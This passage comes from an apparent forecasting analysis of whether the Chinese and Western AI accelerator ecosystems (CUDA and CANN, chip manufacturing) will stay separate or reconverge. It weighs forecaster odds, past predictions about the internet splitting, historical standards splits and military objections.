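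Forecasters expect little AI chip manufacturing to cross the divide between China and the West. In *Will any of the following Western AI chip makers* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), they gave Nvidia, AMD and Google each a 5 percent chance of having accelerators made in China before 2033. They gave the French cloud company OVH a 29 percent chance of buying Chinese-made accelerators before 2028. Their record on related questions is too short to judge. They gave a 50 percent chance to a large Chinese order of American or allied chips before 2027, and the order happened (Metaculus, 2024).

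Earlier predictions about the internet are a reason for caution. In 2018 Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was asked about the next 10 to 15 years and predicted separate internets led by China and the United States (GZERO Media, 2018). Eight years later, China's filters are stronger, but both countries still use the same protocols.

In 2020 Robert Knake, a former White House official, predicted that China would set up a separate DNS root within the decade. Mueller (2020), in *The Knake-Mueller Wager*, offered to bet $500 against it and set conditions that anyone could check. China would have to publish a root file with different contents, require its own networks to use only that file, offer it to other countries and win Russia's support, all before 1 January 2030. Mueller was doubtful mainly because China could already block what it wanted without causing incompatibility. By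 December 2026 China had not met even the first condition.

### Does AI move too fast for these comparisons?

Railways have some of the longest splits in the data, including Spain's at 180 years, but they are a poor guide to how long AI chips will stay divided. The estimates for accelerator software are therefore based on equipment that gets replaced, where half of the splits had ended by year 19.

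Even that could be too slow if the length of a split depends on how often the technology is replaced. The first three mobile splits lasted between 1.3 and 1.9 generations of about ten years each. Nvidia introduces a major new design roughly every two years, so the same ratio would imply splits of three to four years. But CUDA and CANN have been incompatible since 2018, or about four generations, despite the faster design cycle.

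Other parts of the process are slow. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Governments also change policy on their own schedule. The objection is much stronger for adapters, because agents can rewrite code quickly and Chinese chips already support new models on release day instead of months later. The bridging estimates account for this speed. If porting took almost no work, those estimates should rise further, but reconvergence would still depend on whether governments wanted it.

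### Do military stakes make past cases irrelevant?

AI can help armies plan, find targets and attack computer networks, so governments may accept drawbacks of separate standards that they would not have accepted for television or phones. But satellite navigation and Soviet computers also had military stakes, and both split. Applied to only these two cases, the formula used for the other base rates gives 2.5/3, or 83 percent, which is within the range for accelerator software.

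Military rivalry did not prevent later compatibility in computing or satellite navigation. Soviet planners copied IBM's design, and ordinary receivers now combine GPS with rival satellite systems. Armed forces can use separate systems without forcing everyone else to do so.

The objection is stronger if a government comes to see shared software itself as a danger, for instance because improvements to a common compiler would also help its rival's weapons programmes. It might then block adapters and refuse a common standard even if conversion cost nothing. Neither country has gone that far with PyTorch or MCP. If one did, it would be reasonable to halve the odds of reconvergence again, lowering the estimate for accelerator software by 2045 from 33 to 20 percent.
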